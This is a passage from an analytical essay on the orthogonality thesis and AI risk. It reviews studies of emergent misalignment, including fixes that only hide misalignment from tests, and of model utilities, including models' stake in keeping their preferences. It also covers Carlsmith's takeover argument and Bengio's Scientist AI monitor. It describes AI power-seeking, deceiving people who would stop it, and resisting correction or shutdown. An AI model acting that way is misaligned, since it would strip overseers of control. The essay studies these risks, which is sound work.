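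The change is often reversible. *Examining the Impact of Data and Training Methods* (2026) reports that fine-tuning misaligned models again on good examples usually returned the rate of misalignment to a low level, even when those examples had little to do with the bad ones that had caused the problem. But Domingues and colleagues mention that some remedies only hide the misalignment, so that a model passes the standard tests and still misbehaves when triggered by something in the context.

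Emergent misalignment seems to support one part of Heylighen's view and count against another. If a model's values were independent of each other, training it on a few thousand lines of bad code should have affected only how it writes code. Its values are evidently connected, as Heylighen would expect. In *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*, Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026) found that the effect varies across questions and that the original model's internal activity could partly predict which answers would be worst. An engineer who wanted to give a language model one strange goal might therefore accidentally change many other things about it. But values seem to be linked much more strongly to each other than to knowledge, and the orthogonality thesis concerns only the link between values and knowledge.

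Giving bad answers is also different from having a final goal. A model may call for the end of humanity in one reply and help with someone's homework in the next, and these tests don't show that it works towards any goal between replies.

### Whether more capable models share the same values

If intelligence led to particular goals, we might expect AI systems to become more alike in what they want as they become more capable. Mazeika, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *Utility Engineering*, report something like this. They gave 23 language models pairs of outcomes from a list of 500, which included "You receive a pet parrot" and "AIs gain the legal right to own property". Each model had to say which it preferred by answering only "A" or "B". Mazeika and colleagues asked each question several times with the options in both orders, and then gave every outcome an average utility μ and a variance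 σ² so as to fit the choices as closely as possible. For two outcomes *x* and *y*:

$$\text{chance of picking }x=\Phi(d),\qquad d=\frac{\mu_x-\mu_y}{\sqrt{\sigma_x^2+\sigma_y^2}}$$

Here *d* is the gap between the two average utilities, scaled by how much the utilities vary, and Φ converts it into a probability using the bell curve. If the parrot has an average utility of 1, the property right has an average of 0, and both variances are 1, the model should pick the parrot about 76% of the time.

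The formula fitted larger models' preferences better, and those preferences formed fewer cycles like the one with tea, coffee and cocoa. Random preferences would form a cycle in a quarter of all sets of three outcomes, but the largest models' preferences did so in less than 1%. The value that more capable models placed on a gamble was also closer to the average utility of its possible results. When Mazeika and colleagues asked open questions, such as which painting to save from a fire, the largest models named the option with the highest fitted utility more than 60% of the time.

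They also found that different models' utilities became more similar as the models became more capable. This looks like evidence for what Taylor calls the diagonality thesis, that final goals converge as intelligence increases. But some of the values they found are hard to see as the result of good thinking. GPT-4o's choices implied that one life in Japan was worth about ten in the United States, and that its own wellbeing mattered more than that of a middle-class American.

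None of the usual fixed criteria matched the models' preferences. Mazeika and colleagues tested one of them, fitness, by checking whether models preferred outcomes that would spread AI systems similar to themselves. They found a moderate correlation, which they describe as preliminary.

A result from Mazeika and colleagues also supports the argument that agents protect their goals. They asked models to rate futures in which one of the model's present preferences was reversed. Among larger models, the stronger the preference, the lower the model tended to rate that future. Mazeika and colleagues note that this doesn't show that present models actively resist changes to their values.

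The main objection to treating the convergence as evidence about intelligence is that the models learned from much of the same text. Mazeika and colleagues themselves suggest this is the likely explanation. *Displacement Geometry Captures Platonic Shared Reality Across Models and Modalities* (2026) notes that Llama, Gemma, Mistral and OLMo, model families from different developers, all draw on overlapping collections of web pages, code, books and Wikipedia. It says complete independence is unattainable at this scale.

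The objection is stronger because these models learn to predict text. *Convergence and Divergence of Language Models under Different Random Seeds* (2025) observes that if language models could fit the distribution of their training text perfectly, they would all become the same model. Larger models usually come closer to that distribution. So if most writers in the training text express one opinion, better predictors will tend to express it too, whether or not it is wise. Developers then train their models further, often towards similar ideas of a good assistant.

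Overlapping training data may not explain all the similarities between capable models. *Displacement Geometry* found shared structure between models of images and models of language, whose training data are very different. This suggests that some of the similarity comes from the world they both represent, though the paper acknowledges that nobody has fully separated the effects of shared data from those of a shared world. The similarity is also only in how the models represent things, and two systems could represent a forest in the same way but disagree about whether to cut it down.

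A better test would compare equally capable models trained on texts with very different values. Emergent misalignment is a rough substitute, since it moves a model away from the common values while barely changing its MMLU score. Mazeika and colleagues also used MMLU as their main measure of ability, so at least by that measure, a model can move away from the common values without losing much ability.

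### Doubts about forced choices

The choices also may not reveal anything as stable as a goal. A model that always answers "A" will pick each outcome half the time when experimenters present the pair in both orders. The method of Mazeika and colleagues then treats the model as indifferent between the outcomes, although it may not have compared them. *LLMs Contain Multitudes* (2026) objects more generally to treating a model as having one set of values. Researchers turned to forced choices partly because questionnaire results varied with the language of the prompt and the order of the questions. But the paper argues that a model's preferences also change with the context in which people use it, whereas Mazeika and colleagues treat the remaining inconsistencies as random variation.

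*Multiple latent orderings better predict language model preferences* (2026) found that a model's choices fit several hidden rankings better than a single one. Suppose a model ranks outcomes as a doctor would in 60% of its answers and as an investor would in the other 40%. Averaging its answers would give a single noisy ranking that matches neither the doctor's nor the investor's.

A model's stated preferences can also fail to affect what it does. *When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives* (2026) repeated the procedure with seven newer models, and the fitted utilities predicted 94.4% of the choices held out of the fitting. So the consistency is real and isn't limited to the models that Mazeika and colleagues tested. But when the paper used the same rankings in experiments on behavior, it found a "utility-behavior gap". We would hesitate to call opera one of a person's goals if she always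 said she preferred it to football but never made any effort to see one.

### Incoherent failures

Hägele, Gema and colleagues (2026), in *The Hot Mess of AI*, studied coherence in a different way, by giving a model the same problem many times and looking at its mistakes. A model that always picks the same wrong answer has a consistent bias. A model that picks a different wrong answer each time is merely erratic. They separated the two with a standard formula from statistics:

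$$\text{error}=\text{bias}^2+\text{variance}\qquad\qquad \text{incoherence}=\frac{\text{variance}}{\text{error}}$$

The researchers tested Claude Sonnet 4, o3-mini, o4-mini and the Qwen3 family on science questions, general knowledge, programming and questions about AI safety, usually with at least 30 attempts at each problem. The longer the models reasoned or the more actions they took, the larger the share of their error that came from variance. Even on the same problem, a model's answers were more erratic when it happened to think for longer than usual, though about as accurate on average.

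Larger models were more coherent than smaller ones on easy questions. On the hardest questions, they were often less coherent, although Hägele and colleagues describe this trend as noisy. They also trained models to imitate a simple program that moves step by step towards the lowest point of a curved surface. As the models got larger, their bias fell faster than their variance. Hägele and colleagues take this to mean that the models learned the right objective sooner than they learned to pursue it reliably over many steps.

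Incoherence in this sense is the share of a model's error that comes from variance, so it can rise even when variance falls. Suppose a small model has a squared bias of 0.20 and a variance of 0.10, while a large one has 0.05 for both. The large model has half the variance and a third of the error, but its incoherence is 50%, compared with 33% for the small one. So the results don't show that larger models behave more randomly overall.

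These results do count against assuming that a capable system must pursue some goal consistently, whether that goal is truth or paperclips. They may differ from Mazeika and colleagues' results partly because the tasks differ. Mazeika and colleagues had models choose between two short descriptions, which takes a single word and so resembles the easy questions on which larger models were also more coherent here.

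Hägele and colleagues could measure bias only where they knew the right answer. A model with a hidden goal might act on it very consistently in situations they didn't test. Hägele and colleagues also found that combining several attempts reduced the variance without changing the bias, so a developer could make an agent more consistent in some settings. This is harder for an agent that acts in the world, because it often can't undo one attempt before making another.

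### Ability and the use of ability

A model may fail at a task because it can't do it or because it doesn't try very hard. Everitt, Gârbacea and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating the Goal-Directedness of Large Language Models*, separated the two by comparing what a model achieves with what it could achieve if it used all its abilities:

$$\text{goal-directedness}=\frac{\text{actual result}-\text{random result}}{\text{result with full use of abilities}-\text{random result}}$$

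In one task, a model had to build the tallest possible tower from two of several blocks. It could measure each block as often as it liked, but every measurement was slightly wrong, so a careful builder would take several and average them. Everitt and colleagues tested each model's measuring ability separately and used the result to calculate how tall a tower the model should be able to build. If random choices would give a 15 cm tower and full use of the model's abilities would give a 17 cm one, a model that builds a 16 cm tower has a goal-directedness of 0.5.

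Researchers tested eight models from Google DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic in early 2025. Every model took fewer measurements when measuring was only the first step of a larger task than when it was the whole task. Gemini 1.5 Pro wrote that it should probably measure each block several times, then went ahead after measuring each one once. GPT-4o was almost perfect at building a tower to a given plan, but it did no better than other models when it also had to work out the plan. Telling a model to "really go for it" helped, though not enough to close the gap between its performance on single steps and on the larger task.

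The models ranked in roughly the same order of goal-directedness on every task, and that order had little to do with their ability at the separate skills. This supports Bostrom's distinction between ability and the pursuit of goals, since two models can have similar skills and differ in how fully they use them. But Everitt and colleagues measured only how hard a model pursues the goal in its instructions. A model that stops measuring early may instead be pursuing a goal from its training, such as keeping its answers short.

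*A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents* (2026) extended this work by examining a model's internals as well as its behavior. It first tested the agent's general ability, to avoid mistaking a lack of ability for a lack of motivation. The agent performed equally well when the task changed but its difficulty did not, though irrelevant features that looked like goals could distract it. This is some evidence that the agent has a goal that persists across situations, but not that the goal overrides everything else, as making paperclips does for the paperclip maximizer.

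### Compression scores and imitated characters

Prediction and compression are the same criterion, as the example of Ann and Ben showed, so we can test how closely a model's ability to compress text tracks its other abilities. *Compression Represents Intelligence Linearly* (2024) measured how many bits per character different language models needed to encode a text and compared the results with their scores on tests of ability. The correlation was −0.881 for HellaSwag (common sense), −0.951 for TriviaQA (trivia) and −0.890 for MMLU. The correlations are negative because better compressors need fewer bits. Differences in compression statistically account for 78% to 90% of the variance in these scores. When the models compressed textbooks, the correlation with MMLU was −0.930.

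*Compression Represents Intelligence Linearly* calls this a "universal principle", which is too strong for a comparison of models that are all built in similar ways. *Is Compression Really Linear with Code Intelligence?* (2025) questions whether the relation takes the same form for programming, because code, unlike ordinary language, has a strict grammar. Still, the correlations are extremely high, far stronger than the one between intelligence and enjoyment of thinking in people, so compression is a very good measure of ability for language models of this kind.

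In the essay *Simulators* (2022), the pseudonymous writer janus argued that a system trained to predict text can imitate many characters, because the people who wrote the text had many different aims. janus's "prediction orthogonality thesis" holds that a system trained only to predict can imitate agents with any goal, within the limits of its own ability. As the blog post *janus simulators* explains, earlier writers had divided possible AI systems into agents that pursue a goal by themselves, genies that carry out an order and wait for the next one, and oracles that answer questions. janus thought that GPT models were none of these, and so did not see them as agents that want to predict text.

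On this view, the same model can continue a nurse's notes or a poisoner's diary, and it needs much the same knowledge of drugs for both. Its compression score reflects that knowledge and doesn't depend on which of the two it is writing. If the view is right, the best measure of a language model's ability is a very poor predictor of what the model will do for a particular user. The model's behavior depends on the prompt and on any later training that makes some characters more likely than others.

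This would also explain emergent misalignment. Domingues and colleagues report that some researchers think the original model already contains a misaligned character, which training on bad examples strengthens. The model would then keep its knowledge because both characters share it. Others think that the model responds to the intentions implied by the examples, or that the effect comes from the training process itself. Domingues and colleagues say that no one has yet been able to test these explanations against each other, because each rests on different models and data.

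The word "any" in the prediction orthogonality thesis is the hardest part to support. Human writing includes many examples of skilled people who want money, revenge or a cure for a disease, so a good predictor has plenty of material for imitating them. But competent agents that want only paperclips appear almost exclusively in thought experiments and stories, written by people who want other things. To imitate such an agent well, a model would have to apply what it knows about factories and steel to a goal that no skilled writer has ever had. A model that could use its knowledge flexibly might manage this, but imitations of ordinary people don't show that it would.

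## What each reading means for arguments about AI risk

The orthogonality thesis is a step in a serious argument that advanced AI could permanently take control of the future away from people. One example used in that argument is a competent paperclip maximizer, which may exist only in stories. It is much easier to show that a dangerous mind could exist than that somebody will probably build one, so we need to know which of these claims the argument requires.

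### How strong a premise the argument needs

Thorstad discusses a version by the philosopher Joe Carlsmith, which has six premises about what will happen by 2070:

1. It will become possible and affordable to build powerful AI agents.
2. There will be strong incentives to build them.
3. Aligned agents, which want what we want them to want, will be much harder to build than misaligned ones that still look attractive to use.
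4. Some misaligned agents will seek power over people in high-impact ways.
5. This problem will grow until humanity has lost all its power.
6. That loss will be an existential catastrophe, one that ends humanity or permanently ruins its prospects.

The third premise depends on the orthogonality thesis, which isn't on the list. If high intelligence guaranteed good goals, nobody could build a highly intelligent misaligned agent. The thesis doesn't establish the premise's further claim that misaligned agents will be hard to avoid.

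Suppose, for illustration, that each of the six premises has an 80% probability, given the ones before it. The probability that all six are true is then 0.8<sup>6</sup>, or about 26%. If the third premise instead has a probability of only 5%, the probability of all six falls to about 1.6%. Bostrom's thesis implies only that we can't set the third probability to zero on the ground that intelligent agents are bound to be good. It gives us no reason to prefer 80% to 5%.

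Cooper (2022), in *A tale of 2.5 orthogonality theses*, accuses people who worry about AI of switching between claims of different strengths. The weakest is that almost any motives could in theory go with high intelligence. A stronger one is that AI has a substantial chance of being unfriendly. The strongest is that intelligence and motives are almost unrelated, so AI will almost certainly be hostile, since only a tiny share of possible goals leave room for people. Cooper calls this a "motte and bailey" argument, in which someone makes a bold claim and retreats to a modest one when challenged.

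Cooper partly blames the name for the confusion, because many people take "orthogonal" to mean "uncorrelated". In a small poll, 14 of 16 people thought the thesis implied little or no relationship between intelligence and final goals. When Cooper worded the question differently, 10 of 13 chose answers about what is possible. Armstrong's phrase "extremely little constraint" is ambiguous in the same way. It could mean that few combinations of intelligence and goals are impossible, or that we can infer almost nothing about an agent's goals from its intelligence. Cooper points out that nearly all developers want AI that is compatible with human life, which could produce a strong relationship between intelligence and goals in practice even if every combination is possible.

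A contributor to the discussion *orthogonality is expensive* describes another claim people make in the thesis's name, that an AI acquires a silly goal while it is still fairly stupid and keeps that goal while becoming vastly more intelligent. The goal would have to survive a long period of learning and redesign, which Bostrom's thesis doesn't guarantee.

Defenders can reply that they never meant the thesis to show that disaster is likely. Arbital's *Orthogonality Thesis*, a reference article by proponents, says that for each goal "there exists at least one possible agent" that has it, not that every design suits every goal. On this account, the thesis is a reply to people who expect a badly built AI to become nice by itself. Defenders need other premises to show that a good AI is difficult to build.

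*Will artificial agents pursue power by default?* uses the thesis in this modest way. Training a system to be very capable doesn't guarantee that it cares about human welfare, and it is hard to check what the system cares about before using it. So if agents with most goals would tend to seek power, we shouldn't be extremely confident that a new agent won't. That is a good reason not to use the agent, even if we can't show that it will probably cause a disaster.

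That reply justifies caution, but not a forecast that AI will probably destroy us. Cooper's charge is therefore right about anyone who infers that forecast from the thesis alone. But Cooper goes too far in saying that the thesis has almost no practical relevance, because some people do expect intelligence or a love of truth to make AI safe, and the thesis challenges that expectation.

Thorstad adds that misalignment alone isn't enough for a catastrophe. A system that placed slightly too much value on people drinking green tea would be misaligned but not dangerous. The argument requires agents that would pursue power to the point of permanently disempowering humanity. In Stuart Russell's example of how a noble goal might lead that far, someone asks a superintelligent system to cure cancer as quickly as possible, and it gives tumors to every living person so that it can test millions of compounds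 at once.

Thorstad asked GPT-4o whether it would do this. It answered no, because its goal would be to save lives without creating unnecessary harm. He takes this as evidence that language models understand morality too well to make the mistake Russell describes. The answer is good evidence that they know what people would want. But fine-tuning on insecure code made the same model recommend violence, so we can't rely on a model to act well just because it knows what acting well involves. Evidence about how training affects real systems bears on Carlsmith's third premise much more directly than the orthogonality thesis does.

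### Whether the argument uses "intelligence" in two senses

Müller and Cannon (2021), in *Existential risk from AI and orthogonality*, object to the logic of the argument rather than the strength of its premises. *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk* (2025) mentions their paper as an exception in a debate with hardly any systematic scholarly work on the sceptical side. They reduce the argument to two premises:

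1. Superintelligent AI is a realistic prospect, and it would be out of human control.
2. Any level of intelligence can go with any goals.

Müller and Cannon think both premises are true, but in different senses of "intelligence". The first is about general intelligence, which is like ours but greater. The second is about instrumental intelligence, the ability to find good means to a given goal without reflecting on the goal. If so, the premises don't jointly support the conclusion, because "intelligence" changes meaning between them.

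Müller and Cannon consider whether instrumental intelligence might be enough for both premises. A chess program can play far better than any person without threatening anybody, because it considers only the board. In a scenario from Steve Omohundro, a chess computer becomes dangerous when it realizes that it could play better by getting more computing power and making sure that nobody switches it off. To do this, it has to step back from the game and consider more than its moves. An adult steps back in the same way when they let a child win because the point of playing is for both to enjoy it. Müller and Cannon ask why a machine that could step back far enough to consider killing its opponents would not also ask whether winning matters.

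They illustrate the difficulty with "AlphaGo+++", an imaginary and massively improved version of the Go program AlphaGo. According to the standard argument, they say, it could have thoughts such as these:

- I can win by bribing my opponent, so I will rob a bank to pay her.
- I can't win if I am turned off.
- I should kill all humans because that would improve my chances of winning.

Yet it supposedly couldn't have these:

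- Winning by superior play is more honourable than winning by bribery.
- Stabbing the human hurts her, so other things being equal I should avoid it.
- Some things are more important than my winning at Go.

The orthogonality thesis doesn't divide possible thoughts into the two groups that Müller and Cannon describe, though they are right that such a division would be arbitrary. To predict what people will do, AlphaGo+++ would need to know that stabbing hurts them and that they regard bribery as dishonourable. It could even wonder whether Go matters. Müller and Cannon say the thesis denies any relation between intelligence and the ability to reflect on goals, but the thesis is about what an agent could want, and an agent might reflect on its goal at length and still want the same thing.

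They discuss this possibility, that the AI has moral insight but no motive to act on it, as a way to repair the argument. They object that the repair needs its own defence, which is fair. They also say it would make the orthogonality thesis unnecessary. That seems wrong, because a machine that knows what is right and still cares only about Go is an example of what the thesis says is possible.

In *AI, orthogonality and the Müller-Cannon instrumental vs general intelligence distinction*, Häggström (2021) answers that instrumental intelligence is enough for both premises. He can't think of any part of intelligence that wouldn't serve some goal. For instance, ethical reasoning would help a paperclip maximizer negotiate with people. A machine could therefore exceed us in every intellectual task, including ethics, and use all its abilities to make paperclips.

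Häggström uses goal preservation to explain why a paperclip-maximizing machine would rarely change its goal. If it considered whether preserving ecosystems might be a better goal, it would judge the change by how many paperclips would result. It would agree to the change only in special cases, such as when a more powerful AI threatened to destroy every paperclip it could find.

He also offers an ingenious answer to the list of thoughts. A very intelligent agent is less able than a stupid one to conclude that the Moon is made of green cheese, because that is false. Similarly, if "negative utility" means fewer wins at Go, then killing everyone has no negative utility when the number of wins stays the same, and AlphaGo+++ would be intelligent enough to reject the claim that it does. But this answer replaces the moral claim with a claim about Go wins. Häggström does better when he defines the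 badness of killing by something other than the agent's goal, such as lost pleasure. AlphaGo+++ could then agree that killing everyone would be bad in that sense and ask why it should care.

### What Häggström concedes

The evolutionary biologist Patrik Lindenfors asked Häggström why a supremely intelligent paperclip maximizer couldn't see that ecosystems matter more than paperclips. Häggström answered that if it changed its goal for that reason, it had never really been a paperclip maximizer, because its goal had been to make paperclips only until it found something worthier. In his reply to Müller and Cannon, he admits that this answer is a little circular. It assumes that an intelligent agent can have a stable goal of making paperclips, which is part of what he is defending.

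His argument would fail if three controversial claims were all true: objective moral truths exist, any sufficiently intelligent agent can learn them, and learning them would compel the agent to act on them. Häggström calls this combination the Moral Realism Tall Order. He doubts it is true but thinks we should give it some probability.

Even if intelligence forced an AI to follow the moral truth, people might not be safe. Suppose the moral truth is that only pleasure and suffering matter. A perfectly moral superintelligence might then convert all the matter it could reach into whatever produces the most pleasure, including human brains, which would be an inefficient use of the material. Bostrom has suggested a compromise in which almost the whole accessible universe goes to pleasure and humanity keeps the Milky Way. But this would require designers to choose the AI's values, which they couldn't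 do if its intelligence determined them.

We can put both possibilities into one calculation. If *p* is the probability of the Tall Order, *q* the probability of catastrophe if it is true, and *r* the probability of catastrophe if it is false, the overall risk is

$$p\,q+(1-p)\,r$$

With *p* = 0.3, *q* = 0.05 and *r* = 0.2, the risk is 15.5%. Raising *p* to 0.9 lowers it to 6.5%. These numbers are only examples, but they show why Häggström thinks that doubts about the orthogonality thesis reduce the danger without removing it. He himself estimates the risk of an AI-related existential catastrophe in the next hundred years at around 10%.

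Häggström has the stronger argument in the dispute about the two senses of intelligence. An AI could escape human control by being very good at prediction, planning and looking beyond its immediate task, and none of these requires it to give up its final goal. His argument about paperclips applies only to an agent that judges everything by one fixed standard. Such an agent would keep that standard, but developers may not build agents like that. A machine that learned from human writing might be as unsure as we are about what it ultimately wants, and it might decide partly by thinking about it.

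Even then, thinking might not lead every machine to the same goal. Häggström, following a suggestion from Armstrong, pictures an AI's goal moving through the space of possible goals until it settles. The orthogonality thesis suggests that the goal could settle almost anywhere, and the Tall Order that it could settle in only one place. There could also be a moderate number of final goals, each reached from a different range of starting goals. Developers would then have to give the AI a starting goal that leads to a good final one.

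### Whether a fixed criterion would make people safer

If the strongest form of the fixed reading were true, every highly intelligent agent would come to want truth, accurate prediction or fitness for its own sake. That would rule out paperclip maximizers, but it would also prevent developers from building a highly intelligent machine whose final goal was to look after people.

An agent that wanted to know the truth would have a use for telescopes, particle accelerators and a great many computers, all of which need energy and materials. It might also use people as experimental subjects, as in Russell's example of the cancer researcher. Its goal wouldn't require it to be honest with others, so it might lie to anyone who threatened to stop its research.

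People would still be worth studying, but there is a limit to how much it could learn from them. If θ stands for whatever the agent wants to learn about how people work, and $o_1,o_2,\dots$ are its observations of them, then

$$\sum_t I(\theta;o_t\mid o_1,\dots,o_{t-1})\;\le\;H(\theta)$$

The left side is the total information about θ that the agent expects to get from its observations, and the right side is its initial uncertainty. An agent that begins with a billion bits of uncertainty about people can expect to learn at most a billion bits, even if it watches them forever. Once it had learned all it could, it would have no reason to keep them for study. If it also wanted to know about every new event, it would have a reason to keep interesting events going, but it might find something that produced more of them than people do for the same energy.

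People might be safer with this agent than with a paperclip maximizer, at least for a while, because it would want to study them before using their land for something else. That gives them some protection from sudden extinction but very little from mistreatment.

An agent that wanted accurate predictions could be more dangerous to people nearby, because people are hard to predict. It could avoid this difficulty by replacing its observations of the world with predictable ones, as Ring and Orseau's prediction-seeking agent does with its delusion box. It would then need very little, but somebody might unplug the box, so it would want protection, and it could always do more to lower the chance of an interruption. If it had to predict the outside world instead, it might try to make people's lives more uniform or publish self-fulfilling forecasts.

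Fitness would be the worst of the three, because an agent that valued its own spread would never have enough copies. With enough electricity, a thousand copies that doubled in number every year would become more than a billion in 20 years. Hendrycks worries that competition could favour selfish systems even if they don't want to spread for its own sake. An agent that did want this could also plan ahead, behaving well for as long as it depended on people to run the power stations. Wheat has spread across the world by being useful to farmers, but unlike such an agent, it can't learn to do their work. Once machines could do the work people do for them, these agents would lose their main reason to tolerate us.

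Heylighen's view that intelligence and values evolve together is less comforting than it sounds, because an AI that developed under the same pressures as living things would learn what it needed to survive and flourish, not necessarily what humans need. He is reassured about language models because they learned from humans instead.

### Truth-seeking AI

Elon Musk has proposed making AI safe by giving it a love of truth. Silicon Republic's *Elon Musk is working on a ‘truth-seeking’ rival to ChatGPT* (April 2023) reported his plan for a "maximum truth-seeking AI" that would try to understand the nature of the universe. He said such an AI would be "unlikely to annihilate humans because we are an interesting part of the universe". A few months later, he introduced his company xAI with the purpose of "just trying to understand the universe" (Fortune, 2023).

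Musk accepts that AI could have many different goals and recommends one of them, truth-seeking. So his argument is compatible with the orthogonality thesis, and if it is wrong, it is wrong about how a truth-seeking AI would behave. The main objection is that being interesting doesn't protect anyone very well. Biologists find fruit flies fascinating, and they breed and kill them in enormous numbers. A truth-seeking AI could avoid annihilating humanity by keeping a few thousand people in a laboratory. It would also compare what it could learn from us with what else it could learn using the same resources, so we would have to remain more interesting than the alternatives.

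Developers also face a practical difficulty, because they need some method of deciding what is true before they can reward a system for believing it. In February 2026, Newsmax's *Musk* (2026) reported that Elon Musk was praising Grok 4.2, a new version of xAI's chatbot, for answers he considered less politically correct. In his comparison, Grok was the only chatbot to answer "No" when asked whether the United States was built on stolen land, while the others called the question complicated or contested. The answer depends partly on historical facts about wars and treaties, and partly on what counts as theft. If developers reward the confident "No", they are training the system to match a particular judgment, which may or may not be correct.

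Grok's record gives no reason to think that xAI has solved this problem. In July 2025, Grok attacked Jews and repeatedly called itself "MechaHitler" on X, according to Fortune (2025). The episode shows that a company can announce truth-seeking as its purpose and still produce a system that says vile and absurd things. It doesn't refute Musk's prediction about an AI whose goal really is to understand the universe, because nobody has shown that Grok has that goal.

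Musk still thinks truth matters for safety. Marcus's *Musk, Grok, and “rigorous adherence to truth”* quotes him calling such adherence "the only way" to build safe AI. But his recent remarks also stress control. Antena 3's *Elon Musk spune că „umanitatea nu va mai putea controla inteligența artificială”* reports that he told employees of Cursor, a coding company he had recently bought, that people would eventually be unable to control AI. He said his company, now called SpaceXAI, therefore needed to be the first to build technology that could control it automatically. If an AI's curiosity were enough to keep people safe, that technology would be much less urgent.

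### Scientist AI

*Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025), by the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio and colleagues, proposes a "Scientist AI" that would understand the world without caring about anything. This is almost the opposite of Musk's proposal for a machine that cares about understanding the world. In June 2025, Bengio launched a non-profit called LawZero to develop Scientist AI.

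The design has two main parts. One produces theories that could explain the available data, and the other uses them to answer questions. It doesn't rely only on the most probable theory, but averages over many:

$$P(\text{answer}\mid\text{data})=\sum_{T}P(T\mid\text{data})\,P(\text{answer}\mid T)$$

Bengio and colleagues suggest using such a system to check the actions of other AI agents. Suppose an agent proposes to release a new chemical. One theory has a 70% probability and implies a 1% chance of serious harm, while another has a 30% probability and implies a 20% chance. The weighted average is 0.7% plus 6%, or 6.7%. If the owners have set a limit of 2%, the system blocks the action, although the more probable theory alone would have allowed it. The system has to forecast what would happen if the agent went ahead, since blocking the action changes the outcome.

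The Scientist AI proposal uses accurate prediction as the training criterion and aims to keep it from becoming a final goal. It therefore relies on the distinction between a system's training criterion and its goals. If every sufficiently intelligent predictor came to have correct predictions as a goal, a Scientist AI would eventually have a reason to manipulate the world. The experiments with trained systems give no sign that this has to happen, but they do show that training can produce unintended goals. Developers would need to test for such goals, and the 2025 paper presents a design and a research plan, not a working Scientist AI to test.

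The main objection is that people could easily turn the system into part of an agent, as in Armstrong's argument about an Oracle. A company could ask which of a hundred plans would probably make the most money, carry out that plan, and then ask again. It would probably earn more than a company that only asked scientific questions.

The safety check helps only if the owner leaves it on, and it depends on decisions that prediction can't make. Someone has to define serious harm and choose the limit. Even a strict limit on each action can permit a large total risk. If an agent takes 1,000 actions, each with an independent 0.1% chance of causing a disaster, the chance of at least one disaster is

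$$1-0.999^{1000}\approx 63\%$$

A better check would estimate the risk of the whole plan, but this is harder because the agent may not be able to predict all of its later actions. Bengio's proposal still has an important advantage over Musk's. A machine with no final goals has no reason of its own to resist people who want to correct a mistake, while a machine whose final goal is to learn the truth might resist being switched off before it has finished.

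The table gives the final goals that we would expect on each reading, and what they would mean for people.

| Reading | Expected final goals | Consequence for risk |
|---|---|---|
| Open, as a claim about what is possible | Could be almost anything, depending on how people build the system | Intelligence alone doesn't make AI safe, but disaster may still be unlikely |
| Open, as a claim that intelligence and goals are unrelated in practice | Arbitrary, and rarely good for people | Very high, but Bostrom's thesis doesn't support this claim |
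| Fixed as truth | Knowledge | People are worth studying for a while, but may suffer as subjects or lose resources to research |
| Fixed as truth, with moral truths that compel action | Whatever is morally right | Safe only if morality favours keeping people alive and well |
| Fixed as prediction | Correct forecasts | The agent has reasons to simplify the world, or to shut it out and guard against interruption |
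| Fixed as fitness | Its own survival and spread | Competition with people for energy and materials, perhaps after a period of cooperation |
| Fixed only as a training criterion | Possibly none, or something nobody intended | Lower if the system stays without goals, but people can make it part of an agent |
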